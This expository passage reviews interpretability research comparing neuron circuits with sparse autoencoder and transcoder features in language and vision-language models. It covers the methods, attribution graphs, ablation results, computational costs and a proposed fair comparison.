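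Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also dispute the claim that explanations need far more neurons than sparse features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence beginnings such as "The parents" and measured how much it preferred "are" to "is". They ranked units by attribution score, kept the top ones and set all others to their average activation. They then calculated a faithfulness score, which works like the recovered fraction in activation patching. The score is 1 if the kept units preserve the model's whole preference, and 0 if they do no better than setting every unit to its average.

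About 200 feed-forward neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, as small a set as sparse features required. Arora and colleagues explain that earlier comparisons often used the wrong baseline, testing the entries of the feed-forward layer's output vector instead of the neurons' activations, which made the necessary sets about 100 times larger. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* used a similar baseline for CLIP.

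An attribution method called RelP closed the rest of the gap. It needs only one backward pass, and it treats attention weights and the nonlinear parts of activation functions as fixed when computing the gradient. In a second task, small sets of neurons corresponded to steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

This is a strong reply to the argument from distributed concepts, but it concerns sets of neurons rather than single ones. Choosing between "is" and "are" is also much simpler than describing a picture. And a small set of neurons can be enough to perform a task even if nobody can say what each one does.

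### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

Sparse features are meant to separate the concepts that superposition mixes together. A sparse autoencoder learns them as follows:

1. Take a vector x from the model, such as the 2,560 numbers of the residual stream in Gemma-3-4B.
2. Multiply it by an encoder matrix, add a constant vector and set negative results to zero: f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). The list f is much longer than x, and each entry is the activation of one feature.
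3. Keep only a few features active, either by penalising the sum of the activations or by setting all but the k largest to zero.
4. Rebuild the original vector from the remaining features: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each active feature adds its own decoder vector, scaled by its activation.
5. Adjust the weights over many inputs to make the squared difference between x and x̂ as small as possible.

Because only a few features can be active at once, training tends to produce features that each capture a common pattern. In the four-neuron layer above, an autoencoder could learn one feature for neurons 1 and 2 together, which would be active whenever a horse appears.

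A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the model's state. Each transcoder feature has one vector that determines its activation and another that it adds to the residual stream, much like a neuron in a wider feed-forward layer where few units are active.

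Neither method reproduces its target exactly. For a transcoder, the error is

e = MLP(x) − TC(x)

where MLP(x) is the real output of the feed-forward layer and TC(x) is the imitation. Researchers can add e back, so that the model's output stays the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, computes the error of its sparse autoencoders on the original input and holds it fixed. But whatever the model does through e has no features to explain it. After an intervention, the fixed error may also no longer match what the layer would have done.

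Sparse features can also be numerous. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used 425,984 of them for Gemma-2-2B, which has 239,616 feed-forward neurons. Between 10,700 and 31,100 features had a nonzero attribution score in each example.

### Sparse features in captioning models

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B. They used the features to draw attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next word. The contribution of one feature to another is

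A = a · (d · J · e_t)

where a is the first feature's activation, d is its decoder vector and e_t is the encoder vector of the later feature. The matrix J describes how the layers in between carry the signal, with attention patterns held fixed. The graph can therefore show what attention carries from an image patch, but not why the model attends to that patch.

For a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet", the graph ran from general planet features to a feature for both the appearance of Mars and the word "Mars". Features for rockets and space shuttles were also active, although the picture showed neither. A picture of a sea otter also activated features for sea lions and for animals with "sea" in their names. Features that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20.

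Yang and colleagues then suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those they had found for Earth. The features in later layers and the model's output then changed to Earth. This is close to the missing patching experiment for neurons, but it changes a hand-picked group of features, and the model only has to complete a short phrase.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) studied full captions with the same model in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. They gave each layer 40,960 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. For nouns and adjectives in the captions, they used the features to find the most important image patches, then removed those patches. In the published examples, removing the patches found with transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing those found with sparse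 autoencoders.

As a control, the researchers paired pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the selected patches then had almost no effect on the answers. This doesn't show much about transcoders, because the answers don't depend on the picture, so removing patches selected by any method would have little effect.

Damianos and colleagues also tried to use the shape of the attribution graphs to predict whether an answer was hallucinated, that is, described something false. On 150 answers, their predictions had an area under the ROC curve of .68, compared with .55 for their random baseline. On this measure, .5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

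In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image encoder, which processes the picture before it reaches the language model. For each word the captioning model writes, their tool weights the features at each image patch by the attention from that word to the patch, then groups features that are active for the same words. In one caption, they found four topics, each with its own cluster of features. Removing a cluster removed only the matching part of the caption. Neuron ablations have rarely produced such a targeted loss.

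Removing a single sparse feature may not remove a concept. Lim and colleagues warn that the concept can reappear through a related feature. Redundancy therefore complicates ablation for sparse features, as it does for neurons.

*Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* also works in the image encoder and calls its sparse features "neurons". Suppressing a shirt feature removed the shirt from LLaVA-1.5's description of a picture. On questions about whether objects were present, zeroing features specific to each image lowered accuracy from 84.63% to 63.08%, while zeroing random features lowered it only to 84.31%. The random features came from outside each picture's 20 most active ones, so many of them had little or no activity to remove.

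### What sparse features cost and where they fail

Yang and colleagues trained their transcoders for about 60 hours on eight high-end AI processors (H100s). Computing the activations needed to interpret one graph of about 1,000 features took another 20 processor-hours, and people then had to label and group the features. By comparison, Wang and colleagues took about 17 minutes on a single consumer graphics card to find a graded set of neurons for one concept.

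Some learned features are also of little use. Many features in the early layers of Yang and colleagues' transcoders were "dead" (almost never active), and the graphs often contained several near-duplicates of the same visual feature. Damianos and colleagues' transcoders left an average of 4.9% of the variance in the layers' outputs unexplained.

Their features weren't specific to single tokens either. Of the 40,960 features in a layer, only 4 were active for just one of the 2,413 different tokens, while 51.4% were active for between 21 and 100. This test is harsh, because a good horse feature should respond to "horse", "horses" and "pony". But synonyms can't explain the 1,201 features that were active for more than 500 tokens, including 45 that were active for all 2,413.

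None of these studies compares sparse features with feed-forward neurons on the same captioning test, and the wider literature seems to contain no such comparison. Damianos and colleagues compare transcoders only with sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues compare features with neurons, but only in text.

A fair comparison of neurons and transcoder features would use the same model, pictures and attribution method for both. Researchers could remove the top units for "dog" until the word's probability fell by half, then measure how much the probabilities of the other nouns in the caption had changed. They would have to match the total size of the vectors removed, because one feature may have as much effect as many neurons. They would also have to leave the transcoder's error in place and report how much of the word's logit depends on it.
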